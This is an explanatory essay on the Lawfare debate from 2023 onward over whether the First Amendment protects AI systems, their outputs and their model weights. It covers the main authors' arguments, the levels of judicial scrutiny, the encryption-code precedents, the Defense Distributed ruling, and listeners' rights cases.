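# Lawfare's debate on AI and the First Amendment, 2023 to 2025

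## How the debate began, and the legal tests it turns on

Lawfare is a US publication on law and national security, which the Lawfare Institute runs in cooperation with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Starting in March 2023, writers in Lawfare debated whether the US Constitution's First Amendment, which bars government from abridging the freedom of speech, protects AI systems such as ChatGPT. They also debated how strictly courts should review laws that regulate these systems.

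The First Amendment restrains only the government, so a private company can censor its own website or chatbot without violating it. How the amendment applies to AI became a pressing question after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model. Such a model learns statistical patterns from an enormous body of text, then responds to a user's request, or prompt, with new text that reads as if a person had written it.

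### Wittes's argument

Benjamin Wittes, Lawfare's editor in chief, opened the debate on March 31, 2023, with *A Machine With First Amendment Rights*. He wrote that "we have created the first machines with First Amendment rights" and told readers to take the sentence very seriously but not literally. His argument has four steps.

The argument starts from ChatGPT's outputs. ChatGPT writes text, holds conversations and states opinions, although it believes nothing. If a person produced the same material, the First Amendment would cover it. Wittes granted that a language model's text derives from other people's text but thought this irrelevant, because the amendment also protects unoriginal expression. The same issue had already come up on a smaller scale with Google's autocomplete, but its suggestions disappear as soon as the user picks another one, while ChatGPT produces whole texts that remain.

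The second step concerns the companies. Corporations had speech rights long before *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld their right to spend money on political speech. Newspapers, for example, belong to companies that run big machines. Wittes saw one difference between OpenAI and the New York Times Company: the newspaper's presses print what its staff wrote, whereas OpenAI's machine composes the content itself. He thought this difference did not matter legally.

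Third, ChatGPT has no rights against OpenAI, which owns the system and may restrict it freely. OpenAI can train ChatGPT to avoid dangerous or bigoted content, and can switch it off.

The fourth step is that government, by contrast, may act against the model's output only where the First Amendment lets it act against speech, as with defamation, incitement or copyright infringement. Strictly speaking, the right belongs to OpenAI rather than the model. Wittes argued that for a regulator this is "a distinction without a difference", because the limits on government are the same either way.

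In *Does artificial intelligence have free speech rights?*, a podcast that the free speech group FIRE recorded in autumn 2024, Wittes called the essay "intentionally exploratory" and described its thesis as the logical extension of existing doctrine, but also "repulsive". Wittes restated the argument by comparing AI to a printing press. Freedom of the press protected Benjamin Franklin's right to operate a press, rather than the press itself, so the operator's right covers the use of the machine. If a company builds a machine that talks and then chooses not to interfere with it, the government can hardly interfere either. On this view, the machine is protected "functionally, though not doctrinally", and its real regulator is the company that owns it. The one way Wittes saw to avoid this result was for the Supreme Court to declare that its existing doctrine does not apply to AI and start again.

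Nearly all of the argument depends on the second step, where the newspaper comparison is weak. Franklin chose what to print, but OpenAI does not choose, or even know, what ChatGPT will tell a particular user. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, made a similar point on the same podcast, citing a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in a case about social media. Barrett asked, without answering, whether any human has made an expressive choice if a company tells an AI system to remove hateful posts and leaves it to decide what is hateful.

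Still, Wittes was not alone in thinking that existing doctrine would protect machine output. Law professor Peter Salib recounts in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that Lawrence Lessig of Harvard Law School worried in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, that an "unthinking application" of ordinary doctrine would have this result. Lessig took this as a reason to rethink the doctrine.

### Rozenshtein's reply

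Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and a senior editor at Lawfare, replied to Wittes on April 4, 2023, in *ChatGPT and the First Amendment*. He called Wittes "absolutely correct" that any government regulation of large language models would implicate the First Amendment, so the amendment would limit such regulation. They disagreed about what it means to say that a nonhuman thing has rights.

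Rozenshtein went back to the reasons for protecting speech, which are usually grouped into three. Free speech supports the autonomy and self-fulfilment of speakers. It allows a "marketplace of ideas", open communication from which listeners benefit. It also serves democracy by letting citizens take part in politics and keeping a check on those in power. When the law gives speech rights to something that is not a person, it is because somebody thinks this will serve one of these purposes.

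Corporations are the obvious precedent. The justices who decided *Citizens United* knew that a corporation is not a person in the way a human being is. The decision's supporters say that letting corporations invoke speech rights in court advances the purposes of the First Amendment, while its critics say that it subverts them. Rozenshtein set that dispute aside. By the same reasoning, "ChatGPT has First Amendment rights" is shorthand for the claim that the law should limit the government's power over ChatGPT because doing so advances First Amendment values.

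Rozenshtein argued that First Amendment protection should benefit ChatGPT's users, who are listeners when they use it to learn something and speakers when they use it to write something. Their interests alone are reason to be sceptical of attempts to regulate the technology, though Rozenshtein expected some regulation to be permissible. In Rozenshtein's view, neither ChatGPT nor OpenAI has a First Amendment claim of its own, and the people who run OpenAI gain no extra speech rights through the company. Because the corporate form shields them from the company's liabilities, they should not be able to use its resources to enlarge their own rights.

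Wittes had said that it makes no practical difference who holds the right. Rozenshtein thought it matters a great deal, and warned of a "potential disaster" if courts treated OpenAI as entitled to speak freely for its own sake. Every rule would then count as an infringement of the company's rights, and the government could no longer justify one just by showing that its benefits exceed its costs.

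A law might require chatbots to remind users that they are talking to a machine. If OpenAI is the speaker, the state is compelling its speech, and the company can object even if no user is worse off. If the rights belong to users, a court considers what users lose, which is close to nothing. Users would lose a great deal under a law that forbade chatbots to criticize the governor, so that law should be struck down under either theory. The users' theory therefore still limits government, but it allows rules that burden the company and take little from the public.

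Rozenshtein has the stronger argument on this point, with one complication. Companies sue, while users seldom do, and companies can invoke their users' rights while defending their own interests. *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?* (Branum, 2026) describes a wrongful-death suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies in which the judge was "not prepared" to hold that a model's output is speech, but still allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive it.

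### The tests

Neither essay said how much regulation the First Amendment would allow. That depends on a handful of tests the Supreme Court has developed over many decades, and most of the later debate in Lawfare is about which test applies.

The U.S. Courts' *What Does Free Speech Mean?* explains that speech in the constitutional sense includes some actions as well as words. To decide whether an action counts, courts use a two-part test, which the U.S. Supreme Court's *Texas v. Johnson*, a 1989 flag-burning case, restates from an earlier decision. The person must intend to convey a particular message, and those who see the act must be very likely to understand it. Students who wore black armbands to school to protest the Vietnam War met both conditions, but a student who ties on the same cloth to hold a bandage in place meets neither. Intent alone is not enough, because almost any act could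 then count as speech.

Courts wrote this test for conduct and do not ordinarily apply it to printed text, so a great deal depends on whether one regards a model, or the text it produces, as conduct or speech.

**Is the law aimed at the message?** The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, defines a content-based law as one that regulates speech because of its subject matter, topic or substantive message. An incidental restriction has another aim and burdens speech as a side effect. Salib illustrates the difference with music. A limit on loud noise hurts a punk band more than an orchestra playing Mozart, but the band can still play in the daytime, away from homes, or with the amplifier turned down. A ban on punk applies wherever and however the band plays. Salib gives two reasons why courts treat the ban more harshly. The government has to single out an idea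 or a style for disfavour in order to write it, and the ban leaves no other way to express the same thing.

The labels are not always easy to apply. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*, decided in June 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Texas law that requires certain websites with sexual material to check their visitors' ages. The law identifies the websites by what they show, which seems content-based. But the Court upheld the law, holding that the burden on adults was incidental because states may keep minors away from such material. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, warning that the First Amendment "prevents making speech hard, as well as banning it outright".

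Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that regulate speech based on its content. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive means would achieve it. Suppose a town bans only lawn signs about elections, to keep its streets tidy. The ban fails because tidiness is hardly a compelling interest, and a size limit on all signs would keep the streets just as tidy.

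Intermediate scrutiny, which courts apply to most incidental restrictions, is milder. The government's interest need only be important or substantial, it must be unrelated to suppressing expression, and the law must not burden speech substantially more than necessary. Lawyers often call this the O'Brien test, after a 1968 case about a man who burned his draft card. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, 2024) gives the example of a ban on open fires in a dry year. The ban prevents protesters from burning effigies, but it stands because the state wants to prevent wildfires and does not care what the effigies mean.

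Rational-basis review is more lenient than both tests, and almost any sensible law passes it. It applies to laws that restrict only unprotected speech, such as obscenity.

The choice between strict and intermediate scrutiny often settles a case, as Branum notes, but not always. An empirical study of the federal courts found that a fair number of laws survive strict scrutiny, so Salib, who would prefer courts not to apply it to AI, concedes that lawyers are wrong to call it "fatal in fact".

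**Does the speech incite a crime?** The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969)* describes how the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan officer who had talked of revenge at a rally. Under the test from that case, government may punish speech that urges people to break the law only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The test protects a columnist who writes that a shop deserves to lose its windows some day, but not someone who points an angry crowd at the shop and shouts at them to smash the windows now.

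Salib considers this arguably harder for the government to meet than strict scrutiny, because it requires proof of the speaker's state of mind. Several other exceptions also require such proof. A public official who sues for defamation must show "actual malice", meaning the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and a prosecutor in a threats case must show at least recklessness.

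This means Wittes's fourth step leaves government less room to act than it first appears. Wittes left government free to act against incitement and defamation, but those categories assume a speaker with a state of mind. When a model produces something dangerous, its developers have usually tried to prevent it, and it is unclear what it would mean for the model to intend it. Salib adds that the imminence requirement is another obstacle for any rule meant to stop a dangerous model long before anyone comes to harm.

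**Does the law stop speech in advance?** A prior restraint restricts speech before it happens rather than punishing it afterwards. A town imposes one if it makes the local newspaper get the mayor's approval before printing each issue, even if the mayor approves every page. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, gives an example from the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, needed the State Department's permission to share an academic paper about an encryption method, and the department refused. A federal district court held the restriction unconstitutional.

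Rules that require a developer to satisfy the state before releasing a model look much like the mayor's approval if the model is speech, and like ordinary product safety if it is not. (Wittes called OpenAI's power to unplug ChatGPT the ultimate prior restraint, but that was a figure of speech, since the doctrine binds only government.)

### The later exchanges

From 2024 the debate split into three parts, on model weights, model outputs and safety law. Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Rozenshtein argued on April 4, 2024 that there is no general right to distribute them, and Paradis (2024) replied on July 26 in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. On outputs, Volokh (2024) argued on September 27, in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, that the amendment probably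 protects them much as it protects human writing. In a law review article the same year, Salib argued that outputs are no one's protected speech and that the amendment covers them only indirectly and less stringently. Salib and colleagues took up safety law on June 7, 2024, while California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill that would impose safety duties on the developers of the largest models. Lawfare was still publishing on the subject in August 2026, when Branum's essay appeared.

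## Are code and model weights speech?

The dispute over model weights grew out of a government consultation. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that told the Commerce Department to report on powerful AI models whose weights are widely available. Anyone who downloads such a model's weights can run it on their own hardware and retrain it, for example to remove its safeguards. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, or NTIA, asked for public comment in February 2024. Commerce officials were also discussing export controls on AI models. Export controls require a licence to send a technology abroad. Weights posted on the open internet can be downloaded in any country, so controlling their export could also stop people from publishing them at home.

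*Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024) is a letter to the Commerce Secretary, led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla and signed by 23 organizations and 24 academics on March 25, 2024. Most of the letter concerns policy. The signatories wanted the department to judge open models by the risk they add to what people can already do with closed models and ordinary software. They made their constitutional argument in a few words and a footnote, warning that broad export controls "may unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue", since courts might treat weights as they had treated encryption software a generation earlier.

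### The encryption cases

Programmers write source code in a language such as Python, which other programmers can read. A compiler then converts it into object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs.

Daniel Bernstein, the doctoral student who could not get permission to share a paper on encryption, also wanted to publish the source code for Snuffle, the program the paper described. The district court held that source code was speech, like mathematical or musical notation, and thought the same of object code. In 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein on narrower grounds. It found that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas precisely and to check one another's work. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code does when it runs. The panel replied that people write source code for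 other people as well as for computers, and that code does not lose all protection because it is useful. The panel expressed no opinion on object code because the record contained nothing about its expressive uses, as the Third Circuit noted in a footnote in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026).

The panel's opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* has no legal force because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it on September 30, 1999, when the court's judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel. The rehearing never took place because, as Rozenshtein recounts, the State Department settled and let Bernstein post Snuffle. Other courts don't have to follow the panel's reasoning, though several have used it.

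In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit considered the same export rules. A professor wanted to post encryption programs written to show how computers work. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is a means of exchanging ideas about programming, and compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read. But it called for only intermediate scrutiny and sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were constitutional.

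In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit considered DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. The defendant had posted it online as both source code and object code, and film studios sued under a copyright statute that bans trafficking in such tools. The court imagined a novelist who writes a book in ones and zeros, and concluded that the book would have the same protection as one in English. It reasoned that instructions are speech if they convey information that a human can understand, even if they are meant for a computer to carry out.

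The court still ruled for the studios, applying intermediate scrutiny and upholding the ban on posting DeCSS. A recipe does nothing until a cook reads it, understands it and decides to follow it, whereas a program can act at a single click. The court reasoned that the statute applied to DeCSS only because the program could unlock discs. It compared the statute to a ban on skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would apply even if some of the keys carried a slogan.

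These cases therefore support the letter less than its footnote implies. Bernstein is the only one in which an appeals court struck down a restriction on code, and the Ninth Circuit withdrew that opinion.

### Rozenshtein's argument

Rozenshtein answered the letter ten days later. He argued that the slogan "code is speech" misreads Bernstein, which shows only that something can be code and still be speech. For any particular piece of code, a court must ask whether the government is regulating what the code expresses or what the code does.

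Code is not speech merely because people can learn something from it. Rozenshtein borrows an example from Orin Kerr, a law professor who criticized Junger soon after the decision, in which the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand it to someone and let them take it apart. By Junger's reasoning, the lock would be "an expressive means" of exchanging ideas about locks, and robbing a bank would be an expressive means of teaching bank robbery. Everything conveys information about itself, so this standard would erase the line between speech and conduct.

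Rozenshtein proposes that code is speech when people use it much as they use language or notation, so that its expressive role outweighs its practical one. He admits that this is a spectrum with no clear dividing line, but places weights well on the non-speech side. People use weights mainly to make a computer perform inference, which means applying a model to an input. Weights are also a poor medium for communication, since a typical model has billions of them. He compares a few lines of Python that define a toy model with the model's weights. A beginner can follow the Python, but even an expert learns nothing from the list of numbers without running the model or analysing it with sophisticated software.

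One objection is that weights are scientific data. Raw seismograph output is as unreadable as weights are, yet most people would be troubled by a ban on publishing it. Rozenshtein accepts that weights are in a sense a highly compressed version of the training data, and that the First Amendment may protect scientific data. But he distinguishes the two by their main use, since people publish seismograph readings to describe the world and weights to run a model.

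Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. First, a restriction on weights may violate users' rights if it keeps them from using a model at all, just as the government could not ban a video game merely because it consists of object code. He expects this exception to matter little, since most users reach models such as ChatGPT through the cloud without needing the weights. Second, someone might publish weights as a protest, perhaps against AI regulation itself. The First Amendment would then apply, but under intermediate scrutiny, which the government could often satisfy.

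Salib and colleagues added in June 2024 that nobody writes weights, because a training process sets them, and that hardly anyone can read them. Leading experts needed months and a great deal of computing power to begin interpreting one medium-sized model. Weights therefore fail both parts of the test for expressive conduct, since no one intends a particular message and no one would be likely to understand it. A safety law that restricts weights because of their dangerous capabilities targets what they do, and courts have upheld such restrictions even on source code.

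### Paradis's reply

Michel Paradis, a partner at the law firm Steptoe and a lecturer at Columbia Law School, replied in July 2024 that both sides had gone wrong by arguing about "code" in general. An AI system has inputs, outputs, algorithms and a model. The algorithms are instructions for processing an input, and the model, meaning the weights, is the data they operate on. Computer scientists treat the distinction between instructions and data as fundamental, and Paradis argued that First Amendment law should too.

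Courts have long let government restrict instructions fairly freely, such as those for evading taxes, making illegal drugs or hiring a killer. Paradis would therefore apply intermediate scrutiny to most algorithms, but argues that the weights of a large language model are different because they encode a representation of an enormous body of writing, and writing is "pure speech". Laws that directly restrict the creation or distribution of pure speech ordinarily face strict scrutiny. Paradis limits the claim to language models and assumes that a model of protein folding or of the game Go gets whatever protection scientific data gets.

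Paradis answers the objection that no human writes weights by arguing that humans decide what a model learns. Developers carefully choose which texts to train on and how much each should count, and Paradis's doctoral thesis deals with such choices. Copyright law protects a compilation of other people's material because of the compiler's choices. The Supreme Court had just taken a similar view of free speech in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies moderate posts. The majority wrote that "expressive activity includes presenting a curated compilation of speech originally created by others". Paradis asks why selecting texts for a language model should be different if a company's algorithmic selection of posts is expressive.

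On this view, it also doesn't matter that people can't read weights. Nobody can read the pits on a CD or the pulses in a fibre-optic cable until a machine decodes them, and a digital image is also a list of numbers. Paradis concedes that a language model abstracts its source material far more than a format designed to return a faithful copy, and that a model does not convey a discrete idea as a sentence does. But the First Amendment protects instrumental music, which has no literal meaning either.

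Like an image, a model can embody a point of view. Paradis suggests that a model trained on Fox News transcripts would give starkly different results from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. The Chinese government appears to agree that the choice of data matters, since its officials audit training data as well as a model's answers.

Paradis does not think this puts AI beyond regulation. Some national security laws have survived strict scrutiny, and libel, obscenity and trade secret laws would still apply. The government could restrict algorithms designed to behave unpredictably, or forbid AI systems to produce instructions for making illegal drugs. But it could not easily regulate the size, development or distribution of language models themselves.

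### Does it matter that nobody can read the weights?

Paradis is right that unreadability cannot settle the question. The Second Circuit's example in *Corley* of a novel written in ones and zeros supports this. The court also accepted evidence that experienced programmers read object code, which is hard to reconcile with Rozenshtein's remark that courts have wisely avoided treating the distribution of object code as protected expression.

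A CD is still a poor comparison for model weights. A CD player returns the recorded song, while a model returns a new text that depends on the prompt and that nobody put into the file. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) describe training as lossy compression, which permanently discards some information, and compare it to a cake, from which one cannot reliably work out the exact ingredients. A compressed photograph also loses detail, but the viewer still sees what the photographer saw. If the message in the weights is the training text, users will not be able to get most of it back. If it is instead whatever the model goes on to write, the claim that weights are speech depends on whether outputs are speech, and the weights add little to the argument.

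The distinction between instructions and data is also less helpful than Paradis's argument requires. Most language models run on broadly similar algorithms, so the difference between a harmless model and a dangerous one lies mostly in the weights. A government that could restrict only the algorithms could not restrict most of what makes a model dangerous.

Rozenshtein's test has its own problem with player-piano rolls. A roll's only practical use is to operate a machine, and few people can read one, yet a state that banned rolls of protest songs would plainly be censoring music. Rozenshtein could answer, as with the video game, that the ban violates the rights of people who want to hear the songs. That seems a good answer, but it makes his first exception more important, because some people do need the model weights, such as researchers who study a model's internals or firms that cannot send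 their data to someone else's cloud.

The factual claim that nobody can read weights has weakened since 2024. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, argued that most of a network's neurons, its basic computing units, can be understood individually. Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is proving feasible.

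This probably doesn't change the law much. Internal activity exists only while a model runs, and Rozenshtein had already made an exception for reading weights by running them or with specialized software. More importantly, a geologist can learn from a rock even though nobody wrote anything in it. Researchers who study weights mostly learn about the model itself, so Kerr's padlock comparison still applies. The new work could still matter if it changes how people use weights. The Ninth Circuit panel protected source code because cryptographers used it to exchange ideas. If researchers share small models to demonstrate and test ideas about how networks compute, they will have a stronger First Amendment claim than a company that releases a product.

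### Does choosing the training data create a message?

Moody concerns people who present other people's speech. A reader of an anthology or a social media feed sees the pieces that somebody selected, but a person who downloads weights sees none of the training texts. A developer who published its training data would have a much stronger claim under Moody, but many developers do not publish theirs. Nobel and colleagues note that Meta released the weights of its Llama models but not the training data.

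The Fox News model is Paradis's best example, because its answers would reflect the choice of sources, as the developer presumably intended. Most developers select texts largely to make a model competent at thousands of tasks, and it is hard to identify a message in that selection. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, takes a broader view than Paradis and treats the choice of training data, alignment objectives and guardrails as editorial decisions like a newspaper's. That argument would help a company whose guardrails reflect its values, but it would help less if the company gives the weights away, because anyone who downloads them can remove the guardrails.

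Even if courts accepted the whole argument about curation, strict scrutiny would not automatically follow. Music is pure speech too, yet a noise limit faces only intermediate scrutiny. Paradis acknowledges that the Moody majority did not decide whether strict scrutiny applies to rules about algorithmic moderation. In Corley, the closest precedent, the court found that code was speech but upheld the restriction. A ban on models trained on Fox News would target a message, but a rule that applies to every model above a certain size is hard to describe that way. Paradis could reply that a language model's capabilities consist of the texts it can write, so a law about dangerous capabilities is a law about content. Whether that reply works depends on the First Amendment status of the model's outputs.

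### Later scholarship and the courts

Legal writers since then have mostly sided with Rozenshtein on weights. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Paradis. They think the First Amendment likely protects training and inference algorithms, which engineers write, teach and discuss, but not weights, which they compare to object code. By analogy, they argue that a skyscraper's plans communicate ideas among architects and builders, but that this does not extend First Amendment protection to its lift shafts and foundations. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because a language model's function is to produce expression. They also write as if the Ninth Circuit had ruled against protecting object code, but the panel left the question open. In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) likewise conclude that sharing weights is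 conduct, although they accept that people may have a right to receive a model's outputs.

The most important new decision is the Third Circuit's ruling of February 12, 2026, on files for making guns with a 3D printer. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes such files, had challenged a 2018 New Jersey law that makes it a crime to distribute them to people in the state who are not licensed or registered manufacturers. The court, whose territory includes New Jersey, upheld the dismissal of the challenge. It held that the First Amendment can cover computer code but not "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". The judges adopted Kerr's argument and rejected Junger's comparison with musical scores because running code, unlike playing or composing music, is not always expressive.

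Under the new test, anyone claiming protection has to show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. Courts look at whether the code is source or object code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it says, if anything. Defense Distributed had not given the court enough facts to decide and had declined a chance to add more. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling nonetheless improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code, while the Richmond Journal of Law and Technology's *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) called the test a new obstacle for the company.

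No court appears to have ruled on model weights. Under the Third Circuit's test, a company releasing a commercial model would probably struggle to show that its weights are protected speech, because people load weights into machines far more often than they use them to communicate ideas to one another. Paradis's argument that weights are merely data would not be enough by itself. Defense Distributed made much the same argument about its files, calling them "mere information stores" that do not run on their own, and the court still found nothing in the complaint to show that they were expressive. A researcher who publishes weights for other researchers to examine could have a stronger case, with evidence of how colleagues use them.

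The test binds only federal courts in the Third Circuit, which does not include California, where many of the largest AI developers are based. That could change, because the company has asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Defense Distributed (2026) argues that the appeals courts now disagree, and asks whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more" or only code with further signs of expressiveness. New Jersey at first waived its right to respond. According to the docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), the Court then requested a response, which the state filed on November 25, 2026, and the petition is still pending. Even a win for the company might not help AI developers much, since they would still have to show that weights are communicative.

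## Are AI outputs anyone's speech?

Paradis's case for protecting model weights would be stronger if AI outputs were speech. Salib argues by elimination in a law review article that they are nobody's protected speech. Protected speech needs a speaker with First Amendment rights, and Salib considers the system's creators, its users, the system itself and the company that owns it. Other scholars had already argued for each of these candidates.

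### Salib's four candidates

In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects video games because they communicate ideas, as books and films do. Salib's example is *Papers, Please*, in which the player works as a border guard in a totalitarian state. The game's creator has something to say about the banality of evil and must keep the game consistent with that message. The creator may leave some encounters to chance, but those encounters have to take place in the game's fictional country and can't suggest that its regime is humane and wise.

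Language model developers want a system that can say almost anything. GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, though probably nobody at OpenAI knows or wants to say anything about them. If Claude names Paul as its favourite Beatle and Anthropic's engineers all prefer George, nothing has gone wrong. A developer would also find it hard to make a model deliver one message, because the model needs a huge range of text to produce coherent language, and later training shapes its general values and style. A model with Buddhist values would still discuss the weather and the history of Yucatán. Salib compares such training to bringing up a child. If a mother teaches her child to be kind, and the child says "I love Aunt Jennifer", nobody takes this as the mother's opinion.

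Cass Sunstein, another law professor, had suggested that outputs are the user's speech because AI is the user's instrument. Salib replies that people prompt a model to get something they had not thought of. In his example, Amber asks Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and Betty's poem (actually written by GPT-4) mentions cream, which the traditional recipe does not contain. Both the poem and the mistake are Betty's. If Amber then walks down the street chanting the haiku, she adopts it as her own speech. But a rule about what a model may generate applies before the user has read the text. Salib allows an exception for a user who asks a model to repeat a text word for word, and sees little safety benefit in forbidding that.

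The AI itself may be the most natural candidate for the speaker, but it has no rights. Toni Massaro and Helen Norton argued in 2016 that AI speakers could enrich the marketplace of ideas and might one day have an autonomy worth protecting. Salib points out that foreigners, such as Belgians, already meet both conditions, yet the Supreme Court has held that foreigners abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. Nonhumans also lack these rights. In a case involving a talking cat, a federal appeals court wrote that the cat was not a person protected by the Bill of Rights.

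The remaining possible speaker is the company, which Wittes proposed. Salib reads *Citizens United* as treating a corporation as an association of citizens. Pastors who form a newspaper company to print a plea for civil rights keep the protection they would have had as individuals, because speech should not lose protection by passing through a company. By the same logic, speech should not gain protection that way, so if none of the people behind the company can claim an output as their speech, the company can't either.

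This last step depends on the first, since OpenAI could claim the outputs if its engineers could. The argument about users also has a weak point, because people who write with a model often generate, edit and adopt text in one continuous process. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) cites a Ninth Circuit decision that refused to separate the process of creating pure speech from the finished product. On that view, a rule about what a model may suggest for a half-written essay burdens the essay's author. FIRE acknowledges that the D.C. Circuit has given the creation of speech less protection in some settings.

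### The protection Salib leaves

Salib thinks the First Amendment still places some limit on how government may regulate outputs, because people with First Amendment rights may want to hear what a model produces. The Supreme Court considered this kind of interest in *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). American academics had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak at Stanford, but the government refused him a visa under a statute that excluded people who advocated world communism. Mandel had no First Amendment rights, so the question was whether the exclusion violated the rights of the Americans who wished to hear him. The Court accepted that they had a First Amendment interest but upheld the exclusion, requiring little more than a "legitimate and bona fide" reason. Salib would apply the same test to AI outputs.

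Salib's other model treats outputs as tools for speaking, like a loudspeaker or the cables that carry television. It fits someone who uses AI to proofread an essay, or a performance artist who spends a month saying only what an AI dictates through an earpiece. Courts generally review restrictions on such tools under intermediate scrutiny, which is stricter than the test in *Mandel*.

### Volokh's answer

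Volokh's Lawfare essay draws on *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, a 2023 paper he wrote with Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson. Volokh agrees with Salib that AI programs have no rights and, for now, no self to express. But he thinks their creators have a First Amendment claim. Like Paradis, he points to the creators' choice of training data, and adds that they tune the model with human feedback and build in safeguards, often in line with their own ideology. Some work hard to keep out hate speech, while others advertise "uncensored" models. A publisher likewise sets a newspaper's direction by hiring reporters and establishing procedures.

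The newspaper comparison is of limited help because reporters, unlike a model, have speech rights of their own. Volokh also concedes that creators neither intend nor foresee some of what their programs generate, and that four Supreme Court justices have raised doubts. In separate opinions in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the 2024 social media case, Justice Barrett asked her question about AI systems that remove hateful posts, and Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, asked whether an algorithm's decisions are as expressive as a person's if even its makers do not understand them. Both opinions concerned moderating posts, and both justices left their questions open.

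Volokh puts more weight on listeners. The First Amendment protects "speech" and not just speakers, and no matter who composed a text, readers can use it to search for truth or decide how to vote. Courts have protected advertising, corporate speech and foreign propaganda largely for the sake of their audiences. People have a right to read Machiavelli even though the dead have no constitutional rights, and Volokh thinks the same reasoning covers text composed by a program.

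Users are also speakers when they edit and publish what a model drafts. Several appeals courts have recognized a right to record police officers in public, because a recording can become part of what someone later says. Volokh thinks AI programs deserve as much protection as cameras.

The usual exceptions would still apply. Defamation law often requires a state of mind, and Volokh's partial answer is that it can be the company's. Once a person tells the company that its model is producing a particular falsehood about them, it knows and may be liable if it takes no reasonable steps to stop the error. Volokh gave an example on a panel that Lawfare published in November 2024 as *AI Regulation and Free Speech* (Ohm, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2024). An aerospace consultant named Battle sued Microsoft because its search engine, Bing, had merged his biography with that of a man with almost the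 same name, who had been convicted of levying war against the United States. Battle said that he told Microsoft and that the error stayed up for at least a month.

A disclaimer would not protect the company from liability, just as saying "rumor has it" does not protect someone who spreads a false rumor. Volokh also thinks that Section 230, which shields websites from liability for other people's posts, does not protect AI companies, because their programs compose the text themselves. He is less certain about liability for physical harm. The Ninth Circuit rejected a negligence claim against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia with dangerous errors, and the law is unsettled on accurate information that helps criminals, such as how to build a bomb. Notifying the company also does little good when a legislature wants to prevent even the first instance of a harm.

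### How strong is the right to listen?

Salib and Volokh both accept that the First Amendment gives listeners some protection. They disagree mainly about how good a reason the government needs before it restricts what people may hear from a model. On the panel, Rozenshtein predicted that judges would soon adopt the listener theory because it lets them avoid asking whether a model thinks or whom it speaks for. If he is right, which precedent courts choose will matter more than whether they can identify a speaker.

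Volokh relies on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), which he described on the panel as the first case in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal statute under the First Amendment. The statute required the Post Office to hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. Corliss Lamont would have had to return a postcard to get an issue of the *Peking Review*. The Court found even this small burden unconstitutional, without deciding that the Chinese publisher had any rights.

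In a footnote, Salib reads *Lamont* as a case about privacy and compelled speech, because the postcard forced political dissidents to identify themselves to the government. That was part of the problem. But as Barthold notes, the Court described the requirement as a limit on "the unfettered exercise of the addressee's First Amendment rights", which is the language of a right to receive.

Courts give the government unusual freedom over immigration, and Sunstein thinks this explains the result in *Mandel*. Salib answers with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), another immigration case, in which the government tried to deport a foreign union organizer over communist literature. Bridges already lived in the United States and so had speech rights, and the Court protected him much more strongly. Salib also cites *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), which did not involve immigration. The Court let California prison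 officials refuse journalists face-to-face interviews with particular prisoners, and the state's "substantial" reason was enough.

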